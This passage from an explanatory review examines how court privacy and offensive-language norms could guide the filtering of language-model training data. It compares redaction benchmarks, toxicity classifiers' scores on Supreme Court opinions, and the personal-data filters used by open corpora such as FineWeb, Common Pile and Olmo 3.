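The "Jane Doe score" is the score of the version with "Jane Doe" minus the score of a version with a random name. On the true pseudonym cases, it was about 3 points higher for the legal model than for BERT. If the scores use natural logarithms, as is usual, 3 points correspond to a factor of about 20. For example, if BERT assigned "Jane Doe" and "Linda Morris" the same probability, the legal model would typically make "Jane Doe" about 20 times as likely as "Linda Morris".

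Some of that advantage could come from a general tendency to favour the phrase "Jane Doe". The researchers therefore repeated the test on the biographies, where nobody has a pseudonym. The legal model favoured the phrase slightly more than BERT did there too, but its advantage on the court paragraphs remained after they adjusted for this.

The biographies are a weak control, though, because they differ from the test paragraphs in genre as well as in whether the person needs a pseudonym. The legal model may have learned only that "Jane Doe" is common in court opinions. A better control would be opinions in which women sued under their own names, for instance over a broken contract. If the model gave "Jane Doe" a higher probability in harassment cases than in contract cases, it would have learned something about when courts allow pseudonyms. The passages may also give away the name. If the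 next sentence begins "Doe alleges", a model can predict "Doe" without using the facts of the case.

The selection of cases also limits the result. A woman who asked for a pseudonym and didn't get one appears in the opinions under her real name, and a woman who stayed silent because she feared publicity doesn't appear at all. A model can learn from these records how judges have treated the people who came to court, but not how many others needed protection.

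### Doctors' names in benefit appeals

In the third case study, Henderson and colleagues compared the Board of Veterans' Appeals with the Labor Department's appeals board for injured workers. Both agencies judge how severe people's disabilities are. The researchers used a tool to search all of the decisions for details protected by HIPAA, the main American health-privacy law. Neither agency has to follow HIPAA in its decisions.

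The tool flagged nearly every decision. Dates appeared in 99 per cent of them, and names of medical facilities appeared in 96 per cent of the veterans' decisions and all of the workers'. A filter built on HIPAA would therefore damage nearly the whole collection. It would also remove facts that readers need. For example, a veteran's claim may depend on whether hearing loss began during military service, which is hard to explain without dates.

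The tool found a physician's name in about 26 per cent of workers' compensation decisions (roughly 7,300 of 28,000) but in only 0.36 per cent of veterans' board decisions (roughly 3,000 of 840,000). The researchers suggest that the rates differ because the public has more reason to know who the doctors are in workers' compensation cases. Fraud by physicians is more common there, whereas the veterans' board relies on doctors employed by the veterans' department.

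That is plausible, but the counts can't confirm it. One board may habitually write "the examiner" where the other writes "Dr Lopez". The tool was also used on unfamiliar text, and the paper doesn't estimate how many names it missed. A model trained on both sets could do fairly well by recognising which agency had written a passage, without learning anything about fraud. What it had learned would then not help it decide how to treat a doctor's name in a newspaper.

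The researchers didn't train a model on this comparison or run any of their learned filters over a real web corpus. They expected that handling text far from the legal domain would take more work.

### Finding a name and deciding whether to hide it

Since then, many researchers have worked on the easier problem of finding names and other identifiers in a text. Deußer and colleagues list systems for German court decisions, scanned rulings of the Swiss Federal Supreme Court and Californian parole hearings. PSILENCE, a tool for international arbitration, also links expressions that refer to the same person, so that "Martin Keller" and "Mr Keller" get the same replacement.

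Trained models are now good at finding names and other entities in legal text. In *Redakto*, Saha, Röhr and Bießmann (2026) trained three models on German legal documents in which people had marked the names, places, organisations, statutes and court decisions. The best reached an F1 of about 0.95. The models did worse on a small set of clinical texts with 1,439 marked items, which the researchers attribute more to the shortage of labelled examples than to the design of the models.

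German courts routinely omit the parties' names, so a filter following their practice would mainly have to find the names. An American filter would also have to decide whether to remove each person's name. The F1 of 0.95 measures only how well the model finds items, including many that nobody wants to hide. Only about a quarter of the marked items in the German collection were people, places or organisations.

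Even a thorough redaction leaves clues. Deußer and colleagues describe RedactBuster, a model that predicts what type of information someone has removed from a sentence based on the remaining words. It was highly accurate on the Text Anonymization Benchmark, a standard test collection for redaction tools.

*PRvL* (Garza, Kotal and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to a direct comparison of learning and instruction. It tested models trained to find personal details against general models given a request to redact and a few retrieved examples of correct redactions. On 1,000 test passages, a small trained BERT model found 98.2 per cent of the details, GPT-4 found 90 per cent and OpenAI's o3 found 86 per cent. The BERT model was also slightly less likely to remove something harmless.

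The test favoured the trained models because its passages were artificial, with fixed categories of personal detail, and most of those models were trained on the same collection. The general models are also old now. But the result shows that a small, cheap model can beat a much larger one when the task is narrow and examples are plentiful.

### Writing the rule down

Written rules are easier to change than a set of training examples. If the 2026 amendments to the federal rules take effect, court filings will refer to children by pseudonyms instead of initials. A model trained on twenty years of filings would keep using initials until somebody collected enough new filings to retrain it. If the model followed written instructions instead, a developer would only have to edit a sentence in them.

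Arunagiri, Khan and colleagues (2026) at the technology company Mphasis combined the two approaches in *Domain Agnostic Text Redaction from Natural Language Rules Using Instruction Tuning*. They wanted a small model that could apply whatever rule a user wrote. They had a larger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, invent business documents, write redaction rules for them, and apply those rules with an explanation for each redaction. They then trained the small model, Phi-3.5, on the results, so it learned from examples how to follow rules in general rather than what any one rule requires.

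The trained model redacted over 95 per cent of the sensitive material in a hand-marked test set. For each redaction, it also outputs a reason and the rule it applied, which would let a reviewer check its decisions. But none of the rules came from a court, and the researchers built the test set themselves, don't report its size, and didn't compare their model with an untrained one.

Jeon, Kim and Shin (2026) set a much harder test in *RedacBench*. They collected 514 texts, mostly Enron e-mails and messages from Hillary Clinton's time as secretary of state, and wrote 187 confidentiality policies in plain language. One policy requires instructors' names to stay confidential, and another protects "all strategic business, financial, operational, legal, and diplomatic information". They then listed 8,053 facts a reader could infer from the texts and marked which ones each policy covered.

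A model received a text and its policy and had to remove the sensitive facts. A second model then checked which facts a reader could still work out. This gives two scores: the share of sensitive facts removed and the share of other facts kept. The models could either mask words or rewrite the passage, once or twice:

| Model | Masking: removed / kept | One rewrite: removed / kept | Two rewrites: removed / kept |
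|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 39% / 80% | 72% / 49% | 77% / 46% |
| GPT-5-mini | 42% / 76% | 63% / 57% | 81% / 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 45% / 78% | 60% / 69% | 69% / 56% |

After masking, more than half of the sensitive facts could still be inferred from the rest of the text. Rewriting removed more of them, but it also removed much of the other information. After two rewrites, GPT-5-mini had removed about four fifths of the sensitive facts and nearly two thirds of everything else, which would leave little in a training corpus for a model to learn from.

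Court rules don't require anything so thorough. A lawyer who calls Ruth Okafor's son "Robin Roe" has complied with the proposed rule even if readers can still identify him, but Jeon and colleagues would score this as a failure. Their results are therefore a poor estimate of how well a model would apply a court's rule, which usually specifies exactly what the filer must change. They are a better guide to how much a reader could still infer after the filer complies.

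The researchers also found that a model redacts less well if it can't see the whole document. When they gave GPT-4.1-nano texts in pieces, in order, the share of sensitive facts it removed fell from 64 to 55 per cent, because it sometimes needed information that came later in the text. Arunagiri and colleagues' system also works through documents in pieces, so it could have the same problem.

### What a score of 0.58 means

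*RedactionBench* (Brynjólfsson, Jayakrishnan and colleagues, 2026) tested 35 models on 200 documents, about half real and half artificial. The documents include leases, medical reports, server logs and an asylum application form, but no court opinions. The benchmark draws on contextual integrity, Helen Nissenbaum's theory that information flows properly when it follows the norms of the setting in which it was shared.

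The researchers marked some items as mandatory, meaning that a model should always remove them, and others as contextual, meaning that the right choice depends on circumstances the document doesn't settle. They treated everything else as harmless. Their R-Score is a fraction:

R-Score = mandatory items covered / (all mandatory items + penalties for incomplete contextual redactions + penalties for removing harmless text)

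Suppose a letter has ten mandatory items, and a model covers eight of them fully and half of a ninth, so the numerator of its score is 8.5. The denominator starts at 10, the number of mandatory items. The model also removes three quarters of one contextual item, which adds 0.25 to the denominator, and part of the harmless text in two separate places, which adds 2. Its score is 8.5 / 12.25, or about 0.69.

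OpenAI's Privacy Filter, a model made for finding personal details, scored 0.58. A filter could get that score even if it found every mandatory item, because removing a lot of harmless text also lowers the score. No other small specialised model did better. General frontier models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, averaged 0.71 with only a short instruction to prepare the document for public release. On a subset of 48 documents they averaged 0.81, compared with 0.77 for the pooled choices of human volunteers.

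Instructing a model worked better than training one here, whereas training worked better in Garza and colleagues' test. Apart from the newer general models, the most likely explanation is the choice of documents. A trained model does well on text like its training examples, and this benchmark contains 200 different kinds of document, many of them long and messy. Web text is more like these documents than like a tidy set of artificial messages.

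However, the R-Score does not measure the kind of judgement sought in the 2022 case studies. It normally does not penalise a model for leaving a contextual item untouched or for removing it completely. Brynjólfsson and colleagues scored it this way because people disagree about which contextual items to remove. Their 85 volunteers removed 89 per cent of the mandatory items but only 48 per cent of the contextual ones, and some removed nearly all of the contextual items while others removed hardly any.

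This disagreement is a good argument for borrowing from the law. If ordinary people can't agree on whether to hide a detail, a developer has no obvious majority view to copy, but a rule from a public process at least gives a reason for choosing one answer. The disagreement also means that a vague instruction to protect privacy leaves the hard choices to the model.

### Rules, examples or both

When a rule is already written down, stating it to a capable model is now probably the better method. Such rules include the federal redaction rules, the asylum regulation and the committee's advice to write "Maria G." in disability cases. The evidence is indirect, because none of these studies gave a model a court's rule and compared its choices with a judge's. But general models did best on the most varied documents, and the newest ones are stronger than any the researchers tested.

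Examples remain useful where the law gives only a loose test, such as whether someone faces a real danger of physical harm. A developer can include the test and a few of the most similar past decisions in the model's prompt, without further training.

Cost is the other reason to keep training models. Olmo 3's final training mix had about 5.9 trillion tokens. At an illustrative price of one dollar per million tokens, using a general model just to read the mix would cost $5.9 million. It would be cheaper to have the large model apply the written rules to a sample of pages, then train a small model on its decisions and use that for the rest. Deußer and colleagues describe a system for financial documents that works roughly this way. The small model would learn the large one's mistakes, so people would need to check the large model's decisions on the sample before training.

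The immigration decisions could be used for a direct test, since Henderson and colleagues published the labelled paragraphs. A researcher could give a current model the text of 8 CFR 208.6, ask which paragraphs call for initials, and compare its answers with those of the 2022 classifier. The current model may have been trained on the published cases and memorized which ones used initials, so the researcher should use decisions issued after its training ended. An immigration lawyer would also have to read the cases where the model's answer differs from the board's, because the board may not always have made the right choice.

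## What does the law say about offensive language, and do toxicity filters agree?

Most legal rules on offensive language govern how lawyers and judges behave. Unlike privacy rules, they don't require anyone to remove material from a document. A lawyer who insults a witness with a racial slur may face professional discipline, but the transcript will normally still contain the word.

Henderson and colleagues nevertheless find a filtering norm in these rules. Professional codes in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom prohibit overtly biased speech by judges and lawyers, and the authorities regularly punish those who use racist epithets. Most of these incidents happen in speech or outside court. Lawyers have good reason to leave slurs out of written filings, because the other side has an incentive to complain about them. Most slurs in modern legal text are therefore quotations.

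### Quoting offensive words

Courts quote offensive words because the words are often the evidence. If a warehouse worker sues over racial harassment, the judge has to decide how serious the supervisor's remarks were. A reader can't assess that decision if the opinion says only that the supervisor "used inappropriate language". Henderson and colleagues write that American judges commonly spell the words out, but that some people dispute the practice.

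Lawyers' conduct rules seem to allow them to quote offensive language. Zachary Greenberg, a Pennsylvania lawyer, quotes such language from judicial opinions in his seminars on free speech. When the state's highest court added a ban on harassment and discrimination to its conduct rules, he sued, fearing it would apply to his talks. A district judge blocked the ban, but the Third Circuit reversed that decision in *Greenberg v. Lehocky* (2023). It held that Greenberg had no standing to sue, and said the rule does not generally prohibit him from quoting offensive words. The judges did not decide whether the Constitution requires this reading.

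A California statute lets defendants challenge a conviction if a judge, lawyer, police officer, expert witness or juror used racially discriminatory language about them at trial, "whether or not purposeful". The statute exempts anyone "relating language used by another that is relevant to the case". A prosecutor may therefore read out a relevant text message in which a rival used a slur about the defendant.

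Philosophers distinguish between using a word and mentioning it. A supervisor who insults a worker with a word uses it, while a witness who repeats the word in testimony mentions it. Henderson and colleagues advise developers to remove intentional uses of derogatory terms from training data if they want to follow the courts. A word list like the one used to filter C4 would also remove the testimony.

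### When the law removes a mention too

Legislatures are less tolerant of quotation. In the US House of Representatives, members can object to a colleague's words by demanding that the clerk take them down. The Congressional Research Service's *Words Taken Down* (2019) explains that the colleague can usually revise or withdraw the words before anyone rules on them. CU Times' *Taken to the Principal's Office* (2019) reports that the service counted 170 such demands between January 1971 and July 2019. Only 50 led to a ruling, and in half of those the Speaker found nothing disorderly. If the words are ruled disorderly, the House can strike them from the Congressional Record, according to the Congressional Institute's *Decorum Continued*; otherwise they can stay.

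In July 2019 Representative Eric Swalwell repeated a vulgar phrase about African countries, which he attributed to President Trump, to call it racist. He withdrew the vulgar word after a rebuke, but his accusation of racism stayed in the record, as GBH's *The US House May Be the Only Place With Rules Against Calling* (2019) reports. A judge could have quoted the same word in a discrimination ruling. A developer can't learn much from the House's practice because members usually change their own words before a ruling, so the final text doesn't reliably show what the House would have allowed.

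American courts also once kept some quotations out of their records. In Massachusetts, a prosecutor who charged someone with publishing an obscene work normally had to copy its exact words into the indictment. *Commonwealth v. Holmes* (1821) concerned a print from the novel *Fanny Hill*, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's entry on *Commonwealth v. Sharpless*. Chief Justice Parker held that the prosecutor did not have to put an obscene book and picture on the court's records, because the public itself would then "give permanency and notoriety to indecency, in order to punish it". *Commonwealth v. Tarbox* (1848) kept exact quotation as the general rule and required prosecutors who left out the words to describe the work and give their reason in the indictment.

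Parker worried that copying the book into the court's records would preserve it and bring it to more readers. A developer who trains a model on an offensive court exhibit may do something similar. For the few texts that do harm even when quoted, such as a graphic account of child abuse, a developer could adopt the solution in *Tarbox* and substitute a short description and a note on why the original is missing.

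### What the norm leaves alone

A ban on slurs does little about prejudice that people express politely. Henderson and colleagues write that legal norms permit speech affected by implicit bias, and that some lawyers feel obliged to use stereotypes when these may help a client, for example when defending someone charged with sexual assault. They could not measure how much of this speech the Pile of Law contains. The collection also includes old statutes and opinions with words that readers would now consider slurs, and hearings in which elected officials speak under looser rules than lawyers do.

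California's statute goes further here too. FDAP's *The RJA on Appeal Part II* (2023), a training presentation for appeal lawyers, gives the statute's definition of racially discriminatory language, which is language that, to an objective observer, "explicitly or implicitly appeals to racial bias." Examples include racially coded language and comparing the defendant to an animal. In *People v. Stubblefield* (2024), a California appeal court vacated a conviction because of what the prosecution said about the defendant's race. This is one state's rule for criminal cases, but a developer who wants to filter out coded racism can at least cite a public definition of it.

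### Four classifiers and the Supreme Court

Henderson and colleagues tested how toxicity classifiers, which score how offensive a passage is, handle legal text. They ran four of them on sentences from US Supreme Court opinions:

- profanity-check, a small program that looks mainly for swearing and similar language;
- Perspective, a free online service from Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary;
- Detoxify, an open-source model trained on data from Jigsaw's public competitions;
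- Toxigen, a model meant to catch hostility towards minorities even when it contains no slur.

Each classifier gives a sentence a score between 0 and 1. To compare the classifiers in pairs, the researchers used Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance. If pₒ is the share of sentences on which two classifiers agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, then:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

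A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and a kappa of 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Correcting for chance matters because most sentences in an opinion are harmless. Suppose two classifiers read 1,000 sentences and each flags 50, but both flag only 10 of the same sentences. They agree on those 10 and on the 910 that neither flags, so pₒ is 0.92. The agreement expected by chance, pₑ, is 0.05 × 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.905. Kappa is therefore (0.92 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about 0.16. The classifiers agree on 92 per cent of all sentences, but each fails to flag 40 of the 50 sentences that the other flags.

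The tools agreed very little on sentences from old Supreme Court opinions and more on sentences from recent ones. The language of old opinions is less like the online comments that some of these tools were trained on. Detoxify and Perspective may agree more than other pairs because their training data came from similar sources, so a developer shouldn't treat a match between them as independent confirmation.

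### Flagging the civil rights cases

The classifiers flagged a much larger share of sentences in civil rights cases between about 1950 and 1970, when the Court was dismantling legal segregation. For example, 2.5 per cent of the sentences in *Brown v. Board of Education*, which ended official segregation in schools, scored above 0.535 on Perspective. A developer who dropped every document with a sentence above 0.5 would therefore exclude *Brown*.

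Henderson and colleagues suggest that many opinions from this period quoted racist laws before striking them down. If so, the flagged sentences mention offensive language rather than use it. Another explanation is that the classifiers react to words for groups of people. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) recounts that Jigsaw's own early tests found high toxicity scores for harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man". Opinions about segregation can hardly avoid naming racial groups, so their scores could rise even where they quote nothing offensive.

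The scores for single passages from three cases show both problems:

| Case | Passage | profanity-check | Perspective | Detoxify | Toxigen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Hunter v. Erickson* (1969) | States that protection from discrimination is unnecessary for the majority | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.81 |
| *Loving v. Virginia* (1967) | Quotes a law that made interracial marriage a felony | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.94 |
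| *Dred Scott v. Sandford* (1857) | States that a free Black descendant of slaves is not a citizen | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.54 |

The *Loving* passage is a mention, because the Court described the law in order to strike it down, while the *Dred Scott* passage is much closer to a use, because the racist statement is the Court's own conclusion. All four classifiers scored *Loving* higher, so no cut-off on any of them would remove the *Dred Scott* passage and keep the *Loving* one. The *Hunter* sentence neither insults anyone nor quotes an insult, so Toxigen's score of 0.81 is a mistake that teaching the model about quotation would not necessarily fix.

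Henderson and colleagues warn that a filter that keeps or drops whole documents could delete *Hunter* and *Loving* while keeping *Dred Scott*. Whether this happens depends on the tool and the cut-off. According to Hartmann and colleagues, researchers have used cut-offs such as 0.7, often without reporting them. At 0.7, Toxigen would flag *Hunter* and *Loving* but pass *Dred Scott*, while the other classifiers would flag none of the three. At 0.5, Toxigen would flag all three. A real filter would also score the rest of each opinion. *Dred Scott* is extremely long and contains worse passages than the one scored here, so a filter that rejects a document for its single worst sentence might well remove it too.

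Removing *Dred Scott* would not be a good result either, because a model needs to know about the decision to explain why the United States later changed its constitution to make former slaves citizens. The professional norm against slurs is also no reason to remove the opinion, since courts keep old decisions on the record even after rejecting them. The opinion's low toxicity scores are evidence that the classifiers misjudge racist text. A developer could use a better classifier to label the decision as a historical document instead of deleting it.

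### Adding two sentences on each side

In another test, Henderson and colleagues took the 5,000 sentences that Toxigen scored as most toxic, added the two sentences before and after each one, and scored the longer passages. The average score fell by 55 to 57 percentage points, so a sentence that scored 0.90 alone would typically score around 0.34 with the added context.

A good classifier should lower some of these scores. A passage about whether the government may give aid to religious schools was harmless to begin with, so its score was right to fall from 0.77 to 0.01. The score for a passage from *Loving* fell from 0.82 to 0.40 once the added text made it clearer that the Court was describing Virginia's statutes.

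Other scores fell when they should not have. A passage from a famous 1896 dissent against segregated railway carriages calls the Chinese "a race so different from our own" that the country denies them citizenship. The sentence the researchers started from scored 0.78, but the whole passage scored 0.03. The surrounding text doesn't show that the judge was quoting someone else or that he disagreed with the remark. He goes on to complain that a Chinese passenger may ride with white citizens while Black citizens may not. The extra words seem to have diluted the insult without changing its meaning.

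The size of the drop is also hard to interpret because the researchers chose the sentences for their extreme scores, and extreme scores tend to fall when anything about the text changes. A useful control would surround the same sentences with unrelated text, such as a paragraph on shipping law. If the scores fell just as far, the added length would be the cause, since the unrelated text contains no information about whether the judge was quoting.

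This matters for web pages as well as court opinions, because a developer has to choose how much text to score at once. Scoring one sentence at a time removes the context that shows it is a quotation, while an insult in a long passage can go undetected if the passage is scored as a whole. Hartmann and colleagues report that Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of its input, a limit that the published documentation did not mention. Someone who submitted a whole court opinion could have received a score for little more than the names of the parties and the lawyers.

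### Does a longer context window solve the problem?

Henderson and colleagues gave one reason for being stricter than the courts. RoBERTa, a widely used model at the time, could process at most 512 tokens at a time, or roughly 400 words. If a quoted rant fills most of that space, the model gets little of the judge's explanation and learns the rant as if the judge had written it. They expected this reason to matter less as models became able to process longer passages.

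Current models can train on passages of many thousands of tokens, so a quotation in an ordinary opinion and the judge's comments on it usually appear together. But their order matters more than it used to. RoBERTa filled in missing words using the text on both sides, whereas most current language models predict each token only from what comes before it. If an opinion quotes the Virginia law first and rejects it ten paragraphs later, the rejection can't help the model predict the words of the law, though an introduction such as "the Lovings challenge a statute that provides" can. The model can still learn from the later rejection what the Court thought of the law, so a long passage is better than a fragment even when the explanation comes last.

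The argument for a stricter standard still holds for documents that are explained elsewhere. An exhibit in a harassment case might be 30 pages of abusive messages, while a separate brief explains why they were filed. Both documents are in the court's file, but a corpus builder may shuffle them among millions of others. A longer context window doesn't help unless the builder puts the two back together. If that is impractical, leaving out the exhibit is safer than training on the messages as if they were ordinary correspondence.

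### Teaching a model about mention

In 2022, Henderson and colleagues said only that filters were not precise enough to apply the courts' standard. In *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024) tested whether instructions could help. They used pairs of statements in which the first expresses hatred or misinformation and the second answers it. In one pair, the first statement is that Jews are born greedy, and the second is that this claim comes from medieval stereotypes. A good classifier should flag only the first statement in each pair.

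The researchers then gave GPT-4 a definition of use and mention, told it that mentioning hateful language does not make a text hateful, and showed it some examples. They also asked it to reason step by step before answering. The results for hate speech were:

| Classifier | Replies wrongly flagged | Hateful statements missed |
|---|---|---|
| Toxigen | 24% | 78% |
| Perspective (toxicity score) | 20% | 37% |
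| GPT-4 | 9% | 20% |
| GPT-4 with the instructions | 2% | 22% |

The instructions cut the number of replies GPT-4 wrongly flagged by more than four fifths, and it missed only slightly more hateful statements. For misinformation, they cut the share of replies wrongly flagged from 10 to 4 per cent. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so current models may do better.

Two results are less encouraging for legal text. Without the instructions, GPT-4 wrongly flagged 29 per cent of the anti-hate replies that contained quotation marks, compared with 7 per cent of the others. That difference fell just short of statistical significance, but a similar gap among the misinformation replies was significant. This matters for court opinions, which are full of quotation marks. GPT-4's error rate was also higher for replies defending Jewish people (12 per cent) than for replies defending women (about 1 per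 cent). A filter with the same weakness could remove more rulings on antisemitism than on sex discrimination.

How much the distinction matters depends on the text. *Assessing How Hate, Counterspeech, and Toxicity Affect Hate Group Newcomers* (2024) examined replies to people who had recently joined online hate groups. The replies that opposed hatred had high toxicity scores. To test whether quoted slurs explained this, the researchers removed block quotations and replaced common slurs with the word "person". The average scores barely changed, so many of the replies were probably rude themselves. In court opinions, mentions should account for a much larger share of the offensive words, because professional rules discourage lawyers and judges from using slurs themselves.

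People can also abuse an exception for mentions. Someone who wants to spread a racist pamphlet can post all of it under a sentence of mild disapproval. California's requirement of relevance would help, because a filter could check whether the page needs the quoted words for its purpose. A historian might need to quote two sentences of the pamphlet but would seldom need to quote 20 pages.

### Who writes the definition?

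The classifiers disagree partly because their makers meant different things by toxicity. Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as one that is disrespectful, rude or unreasonable and would probably drive others out of a discussion. That makes some sense for newspaper comments, but not for a Supreme Court opinion, which isn't part of a discussion that people might leave. According to a warning in its documentation, Detoxify scores profanity as toxic "regardless of the tone or the intent of the author", whereas courts take both into account.

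Perspective's definition has still been influential. Hartmann and colleagues reviewed 241 papers that used or studied the service and found 29 that used it to filter training data. Jigsaw sometimes retrained the model without clearly announcing it. When other researchers rescored a standard set of test prompts with a later version, about 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic and only 232 changed the other way, roughly halving the number labelled toxic. A developer who reported filtering a corpus "with Perspective at 0.5" therefore did not give others enough information to repeat the work.

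Anyone who wants to check Perspective's 2022 scores for the Supreme Court has less than a month left, and the current version may give different numbers. In its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, Jigsaw says it will keep the service running until 31 December 2026 and will not help users move to another tool. It cites lower demand for a standalone tool of this kind. Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, so researchers can still compare new classifiers with it on those texts.

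Many developers will probably use language models to judge toxicity instead. Some models built for this, such as Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, take their definition from a written policy that the user supplies. Hartmann and colleagues point out that whoever writes the policy therefore chooses the definition, and that people track changes to these policies no better than they tracked changes to older classifiers. They want researchers who use a language model this way to disclose its settings and instructions, and to use human labels where possible.

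A developer could draw on legal rules to write the model's instructions, telling it to flag passages in which the author insults or degrades people because of their race and to pass those in which the author reports someone else's words for a relevant purpose. Under that policy, a careful reader would pass *Hunter* and *Loving* and flag *Dred Scott*. The developer could publish the policy with a date and a version number, much as courts publish amendments to their rules.

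Gligorić and colleagues tested mostly short online statements, so such a policy would still need a trial on court opinions. Old state-court opinions and obscure rulings on workplace harassment would make a better test than famous cases, because a current model could probably recognise *Dred Scott* from a few words. Lawyers would mark which offensive passages are the court's own words before the model sees them.

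## How do the filters in use compare with one built on disclosure rules?

In 2022, none of the prominent corpora that Henderson and colleagues surveyed had a filter for private information. Several open corpora released since then do. Most of these filters look for contact details and account numbers, which is a different set from what a court tells lawyers to remove.

### What the filters look for

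*The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) describes a corpus of 15 trillion tokens from Common Crawl, with e-mail addresses and public IP addresses anonymised before release. That choice also affects other teams that build on the corpus. *Apertus* (2025), the technical report on an open Swiss language model, lists versions of FineWeb and its multilingual successor among the model's main sources of web text. The model in *EngGPT2* (2026) was also trained on FineWeb's descendants, and its developers relied on the makers of their datasets to deal with personal details. If the makers of a shared dataset don't look for birth dates, several models may be trained on them.

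Some newer collections depend less on ordinary web pages. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025) and *Common Corpus* (2025) document large collections of public-domain and openly licensed text, and *The German Commons* (2025) documents a similar one in German. Their filters, and the one that the makers of *Olmo 3* used for academic PDFs, work as follows:

| Corpus | Details covered | What the filter does |
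|---|---|---|
| *The FineWeb Datasets* | E-mail addresses, public IP addresses | Anonymises them |
| *The Common Pile v0.1* | E-mail addresses, phone numbers, IP addresses | Puts a label in their place |
| *Apertus* | E-mail addresses, IP addresses, international bank account numbers | Puts a label in their place |
| *The German Commons* | E-mail addresses, phone numbers, IP addresses, card and bank account numbers, web addresses | Puts generic text in their place |
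| *Common Corpus* | E-mail addresses, phone numbers, IP addresses, bank account numbers, web addresses | Puts realistic invented values in their place |
| *Olmo 3* (PDFs only) | Identity numbers, login details, private facts linked to a person | Drops the document |

Leaving aside the PDFs, none of these filters covers birth dates, children's names or Social Security numbers, all of which the federal court rules protect. Only account numbers are covered by both the filters and the rules. The filters probably target what software can find easily, such as e-mail addresses, which have a distinctive format.

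Even easy items, such as phone numbers, are harder to find than they seem. *Common Corpus* used Presidio, the Microsoft tool that the Stanford group had used to look for Social Security numbers. With its standard settings, Presidio recognised only 55 to 60 per cent of the texts containing phone numbers, because people write the numbers in so many ways. Custom patterns raised this to only 85 per cent.

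Patterns also match things that aren't personal. The *Apertus* team left mathematics and code unfiltered because false matches are so common there. A programmer's e-mail address in a source file may therefore remain in the training data, unless whoever made the underlying dataset had already removed it.

The teams give different reasons for filtering. The Swiss team wanted to stop its model from memorising personal details, while *Common Corpus* cites the GDPR. They don't cite better performance, which is the reason for most other filters. *FineWeb2* (2025) describes choosing filters for a multilingual corpus by training small models on differently filtered text (207 models in one round of tests) and keeping the settings that produced the best benchmark scores. A privacy filter would struggle to be chosen this way, since ordinary benchmarks don't reward a model for not knowing somebody's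 phone number.

A corpus can also meet strict legal standards and do little to protect privacy. Bommarito, Bommarito and Katz (2025), in *The KL3M Data Project*, accept a document only if it was never under copyright, has entered the public domain, or has a licence that allows training without troublesome conditions. They exclude Wikipedia because its licence could oblige developers to release their models on the same terms. But they include nearly 1.9 million federal court documents from the RECAP archive and describe no filter for personal details. If those documents had redaction errors at the rate the Federal Judicial Center found in the district courts, very roughly 16,000 would contain an unredacted birth date.

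### Asking a model whether a document is private

The PDF filter for *Olmo 3* comes closest to a disclosure rule. Its developers found that the same detail could be harmless in one kind of document and private in another. Researchers want readers to see their name and employer on a conference paper, but a bank statement with the same details isn't meant for strangers. The team therefore asked whether each document was of a type "intended for public dissemination."

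People first worked out which types of document were unsuitable and which details mattered. A language model, Gemma 3 12B, then checked the first page of each PDF for sensitive details. A smaller version read the first 5,000 characters and described the type of document. The team's rules combined the two results and removed 4.9 per cent of the PDFs, or nearly 8 million.

This filter would usually miss unredacted Social Security numbers in court filings, because it checks only the first page and most of the numbers are in exhibits. Even if the first page did contain somebody's number, the filing might well pass because it is a type of document intended for the public. A court would tell the lawyer to shorten the number and refile the document, but this filter can only keep a PDF or drop it.

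The leading commercial laboratories disclose much less about their training data. OpenAI masks private individuals' names, which goes further than most of the open corpora do, but the Canadian regulators could not examine this masking. OpenAI (2026) describes how it trained Privacy Filter, a small model that finds personal details. A model from the GPT-5 family labelled the public training texts that had no labels, using all four combinations of two formats and two levels of reasoning effort. The company also inserted personal details into natural passages, and taught the filter to tell real passwords and keys in software from fake ones.

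This recipe could also produce a filter based on disclosure rules. Someone would put the text of the court rule in the labelling model's instructions, so that it marked a child's name but not a lawyer's office address. The small model would then learn the court's distinction instead of the company's.

### How they score offensive text

The *Apertus* team trained a toxicity classifier for each of nine languages, mostly on examples that the *Common Corpus* team had published. The examples have scores for bias about race and origin, gender and sexuality, religion, and ability, as well as for violence and abuse. An example counted as harmful if any of its scores was above zero. The *Apertus* team then removed the 5 per cent of documents in each language that the classifier rated most toxic.

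Judging by Mendu and colleagues' figures for FineWeb, removing 5 per cent of pages may be about right for English. But the filter also removes 5 per cent of pages in Polish and Chinese, whatever share of them is toxic. If only 2 per cent of the pages in some language were toxic, even a perfect classifier would have to remove another 3 per cent that weren't.

Much of the model's English text skipped this filter. The team exempted two collections of educational pages because someone had already selected them with an education-related prompt. Selecting pages this way is a reasonable way to avoid pornography, but it is less clear that it would exclude a well-written essay defending segregation.

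Much of the public-domain text in *Common Corpus* is at least 80 years old, which creates a different problem, because some passages don't meet modern ethical standards. *Common Corpus* uses its own classifier, Celadon, to find them. A filter that treated old text the way courts treat their own old decisions would remove less of this material.

The most awkward case is *The Common Pile v0.1*, which includes millions of American court decisions. It scored them with classifiers trained on online comments from a Jigsaw competition and masked contact details. It applied only the contact-detail filter to British parliamentary debates, and neither filter to documents from the US Government Publishing Office, which include transcripts of congressional hearings. Professional norms would suggest nearly the reverse, since they bind judges more tightly than members of Congress. The team chose filters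 for each source because the sources varied so much, but its choices don't reflect this difference in professional norms.

Filtering reduced the number of court decisions from 6.92 million to 6.74 million, a loss of 2.7 per cent. Some were removed for being too short, so the toxicity filter's share of the loss is unclear. The collection lost only about 1 per cent of its size, so the removed decisions were shorter than average. The makers released both the raw and the filtered text, so anyone could check whether the filters removed *Loving v. Virginia*.

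Henderson and colleagues warn that toxicity filters can unexpectedly affect which groups a corpus represents. For example, sexual health advice for gay men shares some vocabulary with pornography, and C4's word list doesn't distinguish between the two.

### From legal instruments to corpus operations

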